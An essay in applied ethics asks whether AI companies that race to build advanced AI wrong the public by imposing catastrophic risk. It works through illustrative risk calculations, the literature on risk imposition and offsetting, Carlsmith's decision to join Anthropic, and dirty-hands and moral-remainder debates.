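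The other common defence of staying at the frontier is that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, but they say that much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use unless somebody is willing and able to stop when a model fails. A race makes stopping harder. It also leaves less time for research, since if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Even if AI did what its developers intended, a dictator could still misuse it, or a frightened country could start a war to stop its rival.

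There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the game. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. They also tended to take more risks when they had fallen behind and fewer when they were ahead.

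Both sides of the argument can use these results. If leaders can relax, it is better for a careful company to lead, which fits Anthropic's hope that democracies can secure a commanding lead and so avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. But when a careful company pulls ahead, everyone else falls behind, and people who are behind take more risks. The findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analyses of 338 participants, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

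### How much extra risk racing may add

An invented example shows what the requirement of proportion involves. If company A stays out, a rival will build the system with a 25% risk of catastrophe. If A races, it has a 40% chance of winning, and its own system would have a 15% risk. But racing makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The total risk if A races is:

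0.4 × (15 + *d*) + 0.6 × (25 + *d*) = 21 + *d*

Since the risk without A is 25%, racing is justified on risk alone only if *d* is below 4. That limit is A's 40% chance of winning multiplied by its ten-point safety advantage. So a company that is much safer than its rival but unlikely to win can't justify adding much risk. If A's chance of winning were 10%, the limit would be one point.

The Race to the Top would raise the limit. If A's good example cut the rival's risk from 25% to 20%, the total would be 18 + *d*, and A could add up to 7 points of risk. But A might be able to set the same example from second place. If it competed without trying to win, the total would be 20% plus whatever risk its participation added. Racing to win would then be better only if it added less than 2 points more than following did.

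The size of *d* is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the same industry with and without A. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The third company therefore adds 22 points, more than five times A's limit, by making everyone race harder. The fifth adds nothing because, with four, every company already puts as much computing power into research as the model allows.

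These figures are illustrations. Gan took the 75% from someone else's scenario and fitted the model to it. The model also treats all the companies as equally dangerous, so none of them can claim to be safer than the rest, as the racing argument requires. The fifth company adds little risk because the model fixes the industry's total danger at any given speed, however many companies there are. When Gan instead lets each company bring its own danger, more companies always mean more risk in the cases calculated. Still, the model suggests that someone who starts the second or third company in a race needs a much better defence than someone who joins a crowded one.

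A company already in the race could also lower the risk of a catastrophe by holding back on its own. If one of Gan's three companies almost stops its research, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that slowed all three equally would bring it down to 6%. A leader could rightly say that restraint by one company is a poor substitute for a common rule, but a reduction of 18 percentage points is still very large.

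The example compares one risk of catastrophe with another. The comparison is harder when a leader accepts a higher risk of extinction to prevent domination by another state. If racing raises the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points and lowers the risk of domination by 5, it is proportionate only if domination is at least 60% as bad as extinction. Walzer's "supreme emergency" might cover either threat, but people can recover from domination. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could make nuclear war more likely by giving leaders less time to decide in a crisis and making each side fear that the other is about to pull ahead.

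### Relying on one's own estimates

Even in the simple example, a company could easily get the answer wrong, because small errors in its estimates would change the answer and nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. If *d* is 3, A reduces the total risk from 25% to 24% by racing, so racing is barely justified. But racing would increase the risk if A's own system were 18% risky instead of 15%, or if its chance of winning were 29% instead of 40%. Smaller errors could also combine to increase it. If the true figures were 16% for A's system, 24% for the rival's and 37% for A's chance of winning, the limit would fall to 2.96 points, just below the 3 that A adds.

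Leaders are also likely to err in their own favor. A company that expects to make a fortune has a motive to think itself safer than its rivals, and its staff see their own precautions every day but know little about anyone else's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how much can depend on such a belief. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, more time for research makes the technology safer, and a catastrophe brings both players the same loss, *D*, whoever causes it.

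If the players think they are equally safe, the size of *D* has no effect on the race between them, because each would suffer the catastrophe whether it led or followed. They may therefore deploy AGI even when each expects to lose by it overall. Tan then considers what he calls "benevolent preemption", in which a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. This gives it an additional reason to go first, which he calls the "saviour premium":

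*D* × (probability that its own system is safe − probability that its rival's is safe)

With the figures for company A, the difference is 0.85 − 0.75, so the premium is a tenth of the harm the catastrophe would do. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the premium would double. The players who are most afraid of AI and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest incentive to race.

This doesn't show that they are right to race. In the comparison behind the premium, a player who holds back gets the rival's system instead, and going first does not make that system any more dangerous, so *d* is in effect zero. The premium also depends only on what the player believes. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong.

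This problem would remain even if everyone were honest. Tan connects it to the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from Bostrom and colleagues. When several well-meaning people each decide independently whether to do something risky, the one who goes ahead tends to be the one who has most overestimated its value. People who start AI companies because they think they can build AI more safely than anyone else are likely to include those who have most overestimated how safely they can build it.

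Two equally dangerous companies could both wrongly conclude that they reduce risk by racing. Suppose each thinks that its own system has a 15% risk and the other's has 25%, gives itself an even chance of winning, and accepts that racing will add 3 percentage points. Each then calculates that entering the race reduces the risk from 25% to 23%. If both systems really have a 20% risk, the two companies have together raised it to 23%.

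## The wrong that a justified racer would still do

Suppose company A's estimates are right and racing adds only 2 percentage points of risk. The total risk of catastrophe then falls from 25% to 23%, so A should race if risk is all that counts. But A also changes where the risk comes from:

| Chance of a catastrophe from | If A stays out | If A races |
|---|---|---|
| A's system | 0% | 6.8% |
| The rival's system | 25% | 16.2% |
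| Either system | 25% | 23% |

The 6.8% is A's 40% chance of winning multiplied by the 17% risk from the system it would then build. If A had stayed out of the race, nothing it made could have killed anyone. By racing, A exposes billions of people to a risk of death without their consent, which is the most serious wrong that a justified racer might do.

Each person's risk depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill everyone, each of us has about a one in 15 chance of dying because of A's system, compared with one in six in Russian roulette. If it would kill 100 million people, the chance is about one in 1,200.

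### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm they haven't agreed to. It isn't obvious that this wrongs anyone if the harm never happens. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never learns about it. Smith thinks the sleeper had a right against this. A bystander could have used force to prevent it, the state could punish it, and no amount of pleasure could justify it.

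*Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, by the philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, gives a better account of recklessness than the view that only harm wrongs people. On their account, recklessness depends on the probability of harm given the evidence you should have had. If you fire a gun in a crowded street, you are reckless even if an all-knowing ballistics expert could have predicted that the bullet would miss. If only harm wronged people, the sleeper would have no complaint. A would also wrong nobody unless its system actually went wrong, and even then nobody would be left to complain if the system killed everyone.

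Smith cites Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek on the intermediate view that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because it frustrates our interests or reduces our autonomy. This view would explain the sleeper's complaint without a separate right against risk, but Smith doubts that it solves the other puzzles.

The main puzzle is that almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. When you make toast, there is a tiny chance that you will start a fire and kill your neighbour, but making toast surely doesn't violate your neighbour's rights. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm can violate someone's rights. One answer is to set a threshold, so that only fairly large risks count. But suppose the person playing Russian roulette picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. The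 risk falls to one in 600,000, yet doing this for fun still seems outrageous.

David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, answers that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that we are often justified in infringing it. I infringe a right whenever I act against it, but I violate it only if I do so without justification. If I take some of your medicine because I will die without it, I infringe your right to the medicine but do not violate it. Smith objects that making toast is a very trivial reason to infringe anybody's rights, so if it were enough, rights would be worth very little. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both answers and thinks the right against risk imposition cannot survive without a good account of the threshold.

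This dispute doesn't help an AI company much. A one in 15 chance of death is far greater than the risk from a toaster. Even a one in 1,200 chance is above any plausible threshold and far too high to impose on a stranger for fun or profit.

An AI leader who knowingly puts people at risk for the sake of something else can infringe their rights even without intending to endanger them. A company might object that someone playing Russian roulette intends to put others at risk, whereas it does not, a distinction McCarthy drew following a suggestion by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger his neighbour, but this hardly makes his behaviour any better. Imposing a risk may still be worthwhile if it results in a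 lower risk for everyone.

### Whether people who are safer overall can complain

Contractualists judge an act by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether they should do this before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, each of us faces a 23% risk if A races and a 25% risk if A doesn't, so nobody has a good reason to object.

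A's decision to race looks different if we consider the people its system might kill. If the two systems would fail for unrelated reasons, the rival's system would have been safe in three quarters of the cases where A's causes a catastrophe. A therefore has a 5.1% chance of killing people who would have lived if it had stayed out. It also has an 8.3% chance of winning with a safe system and saving people whom the rival would have killed.

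*The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging by the outcome, but only as a live option, and acknowledges that doing so seems to forbid many valuable activities. Here the people saved and the people killed are the same people in different possible futures, so it would be strange for them to prefer the larger risk. If I were one of them, I would have no reason to tell A to stay out. But if A's system did kill me, A would still have killed me, even though A took the risk because it made me safer on average.

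Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from each person's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. He allows others to override this right when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A's racing works to everyone's advantage if its estimates are right. It is much less clear that the system is fair, since A decides for everybody and its owners keep most of the profits.

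The comparison also assumes that the same people face both risks. Barry and Cullity describe Greg, who pollutes one river with his motorboat and removes the same amount of poison from another. The total stays the same, but the people living on the first river are worse off, and he can't justify this to them by pointing to the second river.

When A fears that another company's AI might kill everyone, A is not like Greg, because everyone faces both dangers. A company that races to prevent Chinese domination may be much more like him. Any extra risk of extinction falls on everyone, including people China was never likely to dominate and Chinese citizens whom an American lead would not protect from their own government. These people could say that the company has only made them less safe.

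### "Somebody else would have done it"

A can also say that the 6.8 points of risk replace a larger risk that would have existed anyway. By taking 40% of the rival's chances of winning, A removes 10 points of risk from the rival's system. It adds 6.8 points of its own and another 1.2 by making the rival hurry, so total risk falls by 2 points.

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when we can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with another act that reduces risk. In their most relevant example, as Brian Berkey retells it in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Ned plans a boat trip that would release enough poison to cause, on average, one death from cancer downstream. You pay Ned to stay at home and then take an identical trip yourself. The people downstream are no worse off than if you had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity think you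 have wronged them. They compare your trip with neither of you going boating, and by that comparison you have imposed the whole risk, even though Ned was willing to do the same.

By the same measure, A is responsible for all 6.8 points and gets no credit for keeping the rival from winning. It would not even get credit for safety techniques that the rival copied, because Barry and Cullity treat helping others to pollute less the same way as paying them not to pollute.

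Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of poison, and your trip and Ned's would each add 100. If you take your trip and spend $100 on extracting 100 units, Ned will still go boating and the river will end up with 1,100. If you take your trip but pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend the other $50 on extracting 50 units, the river will end up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity's test allows the first option and forbids the second, although the second costs the same and is safer for everyone downstream. That is a good reason to reject their test as an account of what we may do. If A really lowers the total risk, racing can't be forbidden just because some of the remaining risk comes from A.

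But Berkey agrees that you wrong the people downstream if you merely replace Ned's trip with your own and the poison can't be extracted. You would be using Ned's bad intentions as an excuse to do something for your own enjoyment that nobody may do. He contrasts this with using force against a would-be murderer, whose wrongful intention also permits you to do what you otherwise couldn't. In that case, the victim's interests justify the force, rather than your own.

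An AI company has this better kind of justification if it races to protect the public, but not if it races for the money and mentions its rivals when somebody objects. Most companies probably have both motives, and we could learn something about their relative strength by seeing what a company does when the safer course is less profitable.

Even the better justification differs from the defence of a murder victim, because the defender uses force against the murderer, whereas A puts the people it is protecting at risk. A is more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, but has to ask a patient who is awake. The surgeon can't justify operating without asking by saying that the patient would have been sensible to agree.

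The public is able to give or refuse consent. A company can't ask eight billion people, and if everyone had to agree, one person could stop everything. These difficulties are a reason to seek agreement through governments, imperfect as they are, but they don't mean that people have already consented. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to accepting a risk of extinction either.

So people who are safer overall can still complain about the 6.8 points, because A put their lives at risk on its own authority and has to answer to them for doing so. But they can't say that A made their prospects worse or that it should have stayed out. A has infringed their rights without violating them, unless the estimates were careless and racing actually raised the total risk.

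### Whether a moral rule forbids it outright

Some people in the AI safety movement would not accept even this much justification. They suspect that supporting any company in the race breaks a "deontological bar", a moral rule that we must not break even when doing so would have better results. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and another whose product has an 80% chance of taking it over. Helping the second company seems like endorsing evil. He also mentions an online poll on whether you should become a concentration camp guard if you expected to be only 90% as brutal as your colleagues.

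Alexander tries to formulate such a rule. He rejects "Act as you would want everyone to act" as too strict, because it would require Ukraine to abolish its army, and "Don't be the first to break a rule that others are keeping" as too lax, because it would let him spread misinformation on his blog whenever other bloggers do. He settles on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule has already broken down so badly that keeping it would let your opponents take advantage of you. He concludes that this permits supporting the most responsible AI company, because so many people and so much money already support the others. But he admits that the same reasoning would permit you to take the job as a guard.

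That is a serious problem for his rule. If it can't explain what is wrong with becoming a slightly kinder guard, it probably can't show that there is nothing wrong with building a slightly safer doomsday machine. His defence also works much better for latecomers than for founders. There was more of a norm to protect when only one or two companies were trying to build AGI, and the founders of the next ones helped break it down.

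A reply on the LessWrong forum, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that the bar applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. Otherwise, we would accuse people of breaking a rule when our real disagreement is about the facts. This is fair to an engineer who honestly thinks the danger is science fiction, but Amodei and Musk cannot easily use the same defense, because they have described the danger in public. Judging people only by their beliefs also seems to reward them for not thinking about the risk, so it would be better to judge them by the evidence they ought to have considered, as Barry and Cullity do with recklessness.

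I doubt there is an absolute bar on racing here. A rule that forbade A to race would leave everyone facing a 25% risk instead of a 23% risk, and I find it hard to see whom that would protect. But people who believe in the bar have good reason to distrust calculations like A's. A firm rule is most useful when those who want an exception can easily persuade themselves that they deserve one, and A's case for an exception rests on a margin of only two percentage points.

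### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he left a grant-making organisation to help Anthropic design Claude's character, even though he objects to the risk the company creates. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause or help to cause human extinction or disempowerment. In his view, "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive.

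He also doesn't think medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He says the only viable justification is that somebody else might develop it anyway. He notes that people can misuse this argument too, for instance when they just "want to be part of the action".

Carlsmith reconciles his views with his job by separating what a wiser world would allow from what Anthropic should do in this one. A wiser world would stop every company, including Anthropic, until we knew much more about how to build superintelligence safely. That doesn't mean Anthropic should shut down alone, since some competitors seem determined to go ahead regardless. He thinks, with less confidence than he would like, that the company probably does more good than harm, because it can set good examples, share evidence of danger and support regulation.

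He also says his decision doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is good for the world overall. Someone can do valuable safety work inside a harmful organisation, and he has a fairly strong intuition that this is morally permissible for at least some of the people he knows. He doesn't give a full argument for it, and the camp guard might have the same intuition.

Carlsmith's position is consistent, but the wrong remains. If no company should be able to impose this risk, a company that imposes it is doing something to people that it should never have been able to do, even if stopping alone would make matters worse. He also writes that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should directly face its potential role in human extinction, which would be odd advice if the responsibility lay entirely with governments for failing to prevent the race.

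### Pressure on rivals and broken promises

Besides imposing risk itself, a racer might do wrong by making its rival hurry. A adds 1.2 points of risk this way, which come from the rival's system. The rival has little to complain about, because companies are allowed to compete, but the public has more. A can't take credit for removing 10 points of risk from the rival's system and deny responsibility for the 1.2 points it adds there. Its share of the responsibility is smaller than for the 6.8 points, though, because the rival also decides how much care to take.

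A company may also break promises in order to keep up. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors in Anthropic got the impression that it had committed not to push the frontier forward. Anthropic now does push it forward. If it made that commitment and broke it, he thinks this was bad and a reason to trust its other commitments less. But he believes its reluctance to push the frontier was genuine, because it took costly steps to hold back at first, and he distinguishes between breaking a promise and benefiting from a stated reluctance that you later overcome.

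The distinction is real, but it doesn't clear the company completely. If you let people rely on your stated intentions and accept their money or work as a result, you owe them at least a warning when you change your mind. Critics have made a similar complaint about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. They say the company weakened a requirement to protect its models from theft, so that the requirement no longer covered theft by employees with access to them. Carlsmith hadn't looked into this closely and thought the change might have been reasonable, but he took it as a sign of how little we can rely on voluntary policies as competition intensifies. An investor or employee who relied on a broken promise has a personal complaint that the rest of the public doesn't share, though it is far less serious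 than the complaint about being put at risk of death.

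## The objection that an act cannot be both right and wrong

When Walzer published his paper on dirty hands, most analytic philosophers thought its central claim was self-contradictory. According to Nick and de Wijze, Walzer has said that teachers sometimes gave it to first-year students as an example of philosophical incoherence.

The same objection puts AI leaders in a dilemma. If racing is right, they have nothing to answer for, and if they do have something to answer for, they shouldn't have raced. An executive could use the first claim to refuse any apology or explanation, while a critic could use the second to treat any admission of wrongdoing as proof that the company should close.

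Suppose again that company A lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 25% to 23% by racing, but exposes everyone to a 6.8% risk from its own system. It seems that A should race, and also that racing wrongs the people A puts at risk. If the objection is sound, one of these judgements must be false.

### How the contradiction arises

"A ought to race" and "A ought not to race" do not strictly contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that the contradictory of "A ought to race" is "it is not the case that A ought to race". Deriving a contradiction from two conflicting duties requires further principles, and the best-known derivation uses two. One is agglomeration, which says if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. The other is that "ought" implies "can", so you are only obliged to do what you are able to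 do.

| Line | In general | For company A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You ought to do X. | A ought to race. |
| 2 | You ought to do Y. | A ought not to impose the risk. |
| 3 | You cannot do both. | A cannot race without imposing the risk. |
| 4 | If you ought to do X and ought to do Y, you ought to do both (agglomeration). | If lines 1 and 2 are true, A ought to race without imposing the risk. |
| 5 | So you ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4). | So A ought to race without imposing the risk. |
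| 6 | If you ought to do both, you can do both ("ought" implies "can"). | If A ought to race without imposing the risk, it can. |
| 7 | So it is not the case that you ought to do both (from 3 and 6). | So it is not the case that A ought to race without imposing the risk. |

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions in lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 is false. People who deny that duties can really conflict usually keep the two principles and give up line 1 or line 2. They hold that A either has no duty to race or has no duty to avoid imposing the risk.

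### Giving up one of the principles

Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, where he compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If you discover that two of your beliefs can't both be true, at least one is false and you have a reason to drop it. But two desires can conflict without either being a mistake, and the one you don't satisfy may stay with you as regret. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire in this respect.

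Williams's argument fits Agamemnon, the Greek king of legend who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if he was right to put the fleet first, it doesn't follow that he never had a duty to his daughter. Fives (2024) explains that, on Williams's account, philosophers can rule out such a conflict only by combining the principle that "ought" implies "can" with agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

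Some judgements don't agglomerate. It might be sensible to buy either of two houses but ruinous to buy both. Duties usually do agglomerate, though. If you ought to feed the cat and ought to water the plants, then surely you ought to do both, but we can't draw that conclusion if we reject agglomeration altogether. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, therefore calls Williams's solution too crude. He would make agglomeration conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can". You would still have to do both chores, but line 5 would no longer follow, because A can't do both of the things it ought to do.

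Other philosophers have kept agglomeration and given up "ought implies can". This has some plausibility, since a gambler who has lost the money he borrowed still ought to repay it. But one of the main purposes of a moral theory is to help people decide what to do, and telling A to do something impossible doesn't help it decide.

Another derivation uses neither principle. It assumes that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever that necessarily involves, and that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Suppose that A ought to race. Racing necessarily involves imposing the risk, so A ought to impose the risk. But by line 2, A is forbidden to impose it, so imposing the risk is both obligatory and forbidden.

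The usual reply is to deny that you ought to do everything your duty involves. If robbers have injured a man, you ought to help him, and you can only help a victim of robbery if somebody has robbed him. It doesn't follow that somebody ought to have robbed him. This is a good counterexample, but the robbery isn't part of what you do when you help, whereas putting people at risk is part of what A does when it races. If we gave up the assumption entirely, we couldn't infer from your duty to visit a friend in hospital that you ought to catch the only bus that goes there.

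The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that philosophers have concentrated on the other derivation because Williams's essay was so influential, but it considers the principles in this one harder to deny than those he discussed. So even if Williams was right to reject agglomeration, we can't comfortably say that A ought, all things considered, both to race and not to impose the risk.

Saying that A is merely permitted to race doesn't help. If A must not impose the risk, all things considered, then A isn't permitted to do anything that imposes it, including racing.

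### Changing the circumstances

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defended moral dilemmas in a different way in 1980. In her example, as Greenspan (1983) recounts it, a doctor has two patients who need him equally, and he ought to save each but can't save both. His problem is that he has two real duties and will fail in one whatever he does, not that he doesn't know which patient to save.

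Marcus argued that the doctor's rules are still consistent. She called rules consistent if people could obey all of them in all circumstances in some possible world. In a world where two patients never needed the same doctor at once, the doctor could always obey his rules. By the same standard, "stop the careless company from winning" and "don't expose people to deadly risks without their consent" are consistent. If governments had already stopped every careless company, A could obey both rules by staying at home.

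This is true, but it answers neither derivation, because both concern the duties a person has in this world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must both keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. She could always do both if clients never lied under oath, but that doesn't help her when her client has just committed perjury.

Marcus's definition is still useful, because if our duties conflict only because of the circumstances, we can try to change the circumstances. Marcus also proposed the principle that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that such conflicts don't arise. For people thinking of starting an AI company, this means asking whether it will force them to endanger others. For a company that already exists, it means working for laws or agreements that would make racing unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of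 Philosophy similarly argues that appeals to necessity by politicians with dirty hands should "ring hollow" unless those politicians try to change the situation.

Some philosophers who otherwise reject moral dilemmas accept that people can create them for themselves, for example by knowingly making two promises they can't both keep. If it was reckless to found A, its leaders may be in a dilemma of this kind. But they still need to know what to do now. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that people are often guilty, and that morality still requires them to act rightly from then on. Closing the company wouldn't undo its founding, and it might leave the field to the careless rival. So someone could have been wrong to enter the race and be right to stay in it, and would then have to answer for both decisions.

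### Weak and strong remainders

An easier way to block both derivations is to point out that "ought" can be read differently in lines 1 and 2. In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) separates the verdict on an act all things considered from any *pro tanto* wrong it contains. She uses the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. Suppose you are permitted to turn it. Your justification comes from the five people you save, and it does not cancel the other person's right not to be killed. Eggert therefore concludes that you have wronged that person even though you acted permissibly.

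We can read A's situation in the same way. Line 1 is the verdict that, all things considered, A ought to race. Line 2 means that A has a duty to the people it would endanger, which counts against racing even though other reasons outweigh it. These two claims are consistent because one duty can count in favour of an act while another counts against it, so the derivation about obligatory and forbidden acts no longer works.

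Agglomeration also stops being a problem, because we owe many of our duties to particular people. If you promised Anna that you would be in Leeds at noon and Ben that you would be in London at noon, you owe each of them something. But neither can demand that you be in both cities at once, so you have no duty to do the impossible.

If A infringes particular people's rights while acting permissibly all things considered, the duties it still owes them as a result are a *weak remainder*. A *strong remainder* would exist if racing were wrong all things considered and yet right. The weak remainder involves no contradiction, but the strong one does unless "right" and "wrong" refer to different standards.

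Walzer sometimes writes as if "right" and "wrong" refer to different standards. He says that what a guilty leader did may have been "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms". The words "in utilitarian terms" avoid the contradiction, but they leave open whether anyone should do it. Hearing that racing is right by one standard and wrong by another won't help an engineer decide whether to resign from A, because she needs an answer that takes everything into account.

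Eggert sometimes seems to want more than a weak remainder too. She writes that overriding one of the duties doesn't really resolve the conflict, and that the person commits a wrong whichever course they take. But she also says that a justified act is not wrong all things considered, which keeps her view consistent. Her critics could fairly reply that there is then no paradox. That is a reason to stop calling dirty hands paradoxical, but it doesn't show that the victims are owed nothing.

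Some opponents of moral dilemmas accept that justified acts can leave moral debts. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that you might owe someone an apology for doing the right thing, but denies that you did something wrong. This view is close to the weak remainder, but differs over when to use the word "wrong".

The same distinction applies to the theory of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, which has a weak remainder but not a strong one. Ross thought that a stronger duty could outweigh any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dirty hands says that his theory has no real moral remainder, because you have done nothing wrong if you have weighed your duties conscientiously. But the encyclopedia's article on moral dilemmas cites Ross's own example of breaking a fairly trivial promise in order to help someone in need, after which you should make it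 up to the person you let down.

### Objections to the weak remainder

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, mentions a notice outside a Yorkshire church that read, "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." Taken literally, this rules out even a weak remainder, since it implies that an outweighed duty was never a duty. Several groups of philosophers accept this claim, for different reasons.

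Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, thinks politicians who do horrible things to prevent worse ones are not guilty of moral crimes. He argues that they should always choose the lesser of two evils, and that although they will probably feel guilty afterwards, this doesn't mean they are guilty.

Nielsen is right that feelings are poor evidence of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Bill, who is keeping to the speed limit when a seven-year-old boy on a sledge skids under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him coming. He feels terrible guilt, and we would find it strange if he didn't, but he has done nothing wrong. Saying that guilt would be the *appropriate* feeling for someone with dirty hands doesn't help, because guilt includes the belief that you have done wrong, and we would first have to show that the belief is true.

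The case for a weak remainder therefore has to rest on the risk that A has imposed on other people, rather than on how executives feel. Those people would have the same complaint if A's chief executive felt nothing.

Hare, a utilitarian, gives a fuller explanation of why good people feel guilty about justified acts. In the film *The Cruel Sea*, a naval commander has to choose between dropping depth charges among shipwrecked sailors and letting a submarine escape to sink more ships. He drops the charges and is in anguish. Hare agrees that we would think worse of the commander if he felt no anguish, but doesn't conclude that the commander did wrong.

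Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as not lying, which our upbringing has made part of our character. When these principles conflict, we need critical thinking to work out what is best overall for everyone affected. But we can't stop feeling bound by a principle whenever critical thinking justifies an exception, and Hare thinks we shouldn't want to. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be certain that he ought to lie but would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

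Hare's theory also gives us a reason to worry about executives who have no such feelings. He says we need firm principles partly because we easily "cook" our critical thinking to suit our own interests, and a company that calculates that its racing makes the world safer has a lot to gain from that conclusion. But explaining why the commander should feel bad doesn't settle what he owes the families of the men he killed. For a utilitarian, that ultimately depends on what would do the most good, and the families have no special claim beyond that.

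Other opponents build exceptions into rights. On their view, people have a right only against serious risks that are unjustified, so if A is justified in racing, it hasn't infringed anybody's rights. Eggert objects that we normally use people's rights to help work out what is justified, but on this view we have to know what is justified before we can say what rights anyone has.

These opponents also need to explain why someone who takes your medicine to save his own life should replace it afterwards. They could say that your right includes another condition, that nobody may take your medicine, even in an emergency, unless they replace it when they can. That is a good answer, but they can then add similar conditions to A's permission to race, such as explaining itself to the public and compensating anyone it harms. They have kept the substance of the weak remainder and described it differently.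 Their version could even be stricter, because a company that never met the conditions would not have been justified in racing at all.

Absolutists accept the second half of the dilemma, because they think some acts are always wrong. If racing is one of them, leaders who race are ordinary wrongdoers and don't have dirty hands. But absolutists usually apply this to a short list of acts, such as intentionally killing innocent people, and A doesn't intend to kill anybody. An absolute ban on imposing risks would rule out driving, so absolutists would need a narrower rule, perhaps against gambling with the lives of everyone on Earth. Many people would find that rule attractive, but here, as with a deontological bar, obeying it would leave everyone in more danger.

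Absolutists have a good reply to utilitarians who call them inflexible. Utilitarians also allow no exceptions to their own rule, which is to bring about the best results. The two sides disagree about which rule is absolute, and it isn't obvious that "always maximise happiness" deserves more confidence than "never murder".

A last group places necessity outside morality. They accept that moral reasons are always relevant to what we do but deny that they always override other reasons. An AI leader could then say without contradiction that morality forbids racing but necessity requires it, because the two demands have different sources. Eggert discusses a related idea that Isaiah Berlin found in Machiavelli, that private life and politics have separate moralities and a ruler has to choose the political one. She replies that this doesn't remove the conflict, because political values such as peace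 and justice also conflict with each other.

Placing necessity outside morality is an especially bad defence for AI leaders, because their reasons for racing, to save lives and prevent tyranny, are moral ones. If A has some other necessity in mind, the obvious candidate is its own survival as a business, which doesn't entitle it to endanger anybody. Even a person's own survival may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument in Belsen between Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner, and a professor who thought that the need to survive had replaced morality in the camps. She answered that this meant betraying one's principles to save one's skin.

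### Which duties need which remainder

Most of what critics ask of AI leaders requires only a weak moral remainder. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept much of what they ask for other reasons.

| What A should do | Reason from a weak remainder | Reason a consequentialist could give |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the danger and its reasons for racing | It owes an explanation to the people it puts at risk | Outsiders may find mistakes in its estimates |
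| Avoid any risk it doesn't need to take | Its duty to those people still counts against every added risk | Unnecessary risk makes the expected result worse |
| Help to end the race | It should try to stop needing to infringe rights | A common rule could make everyone safer |
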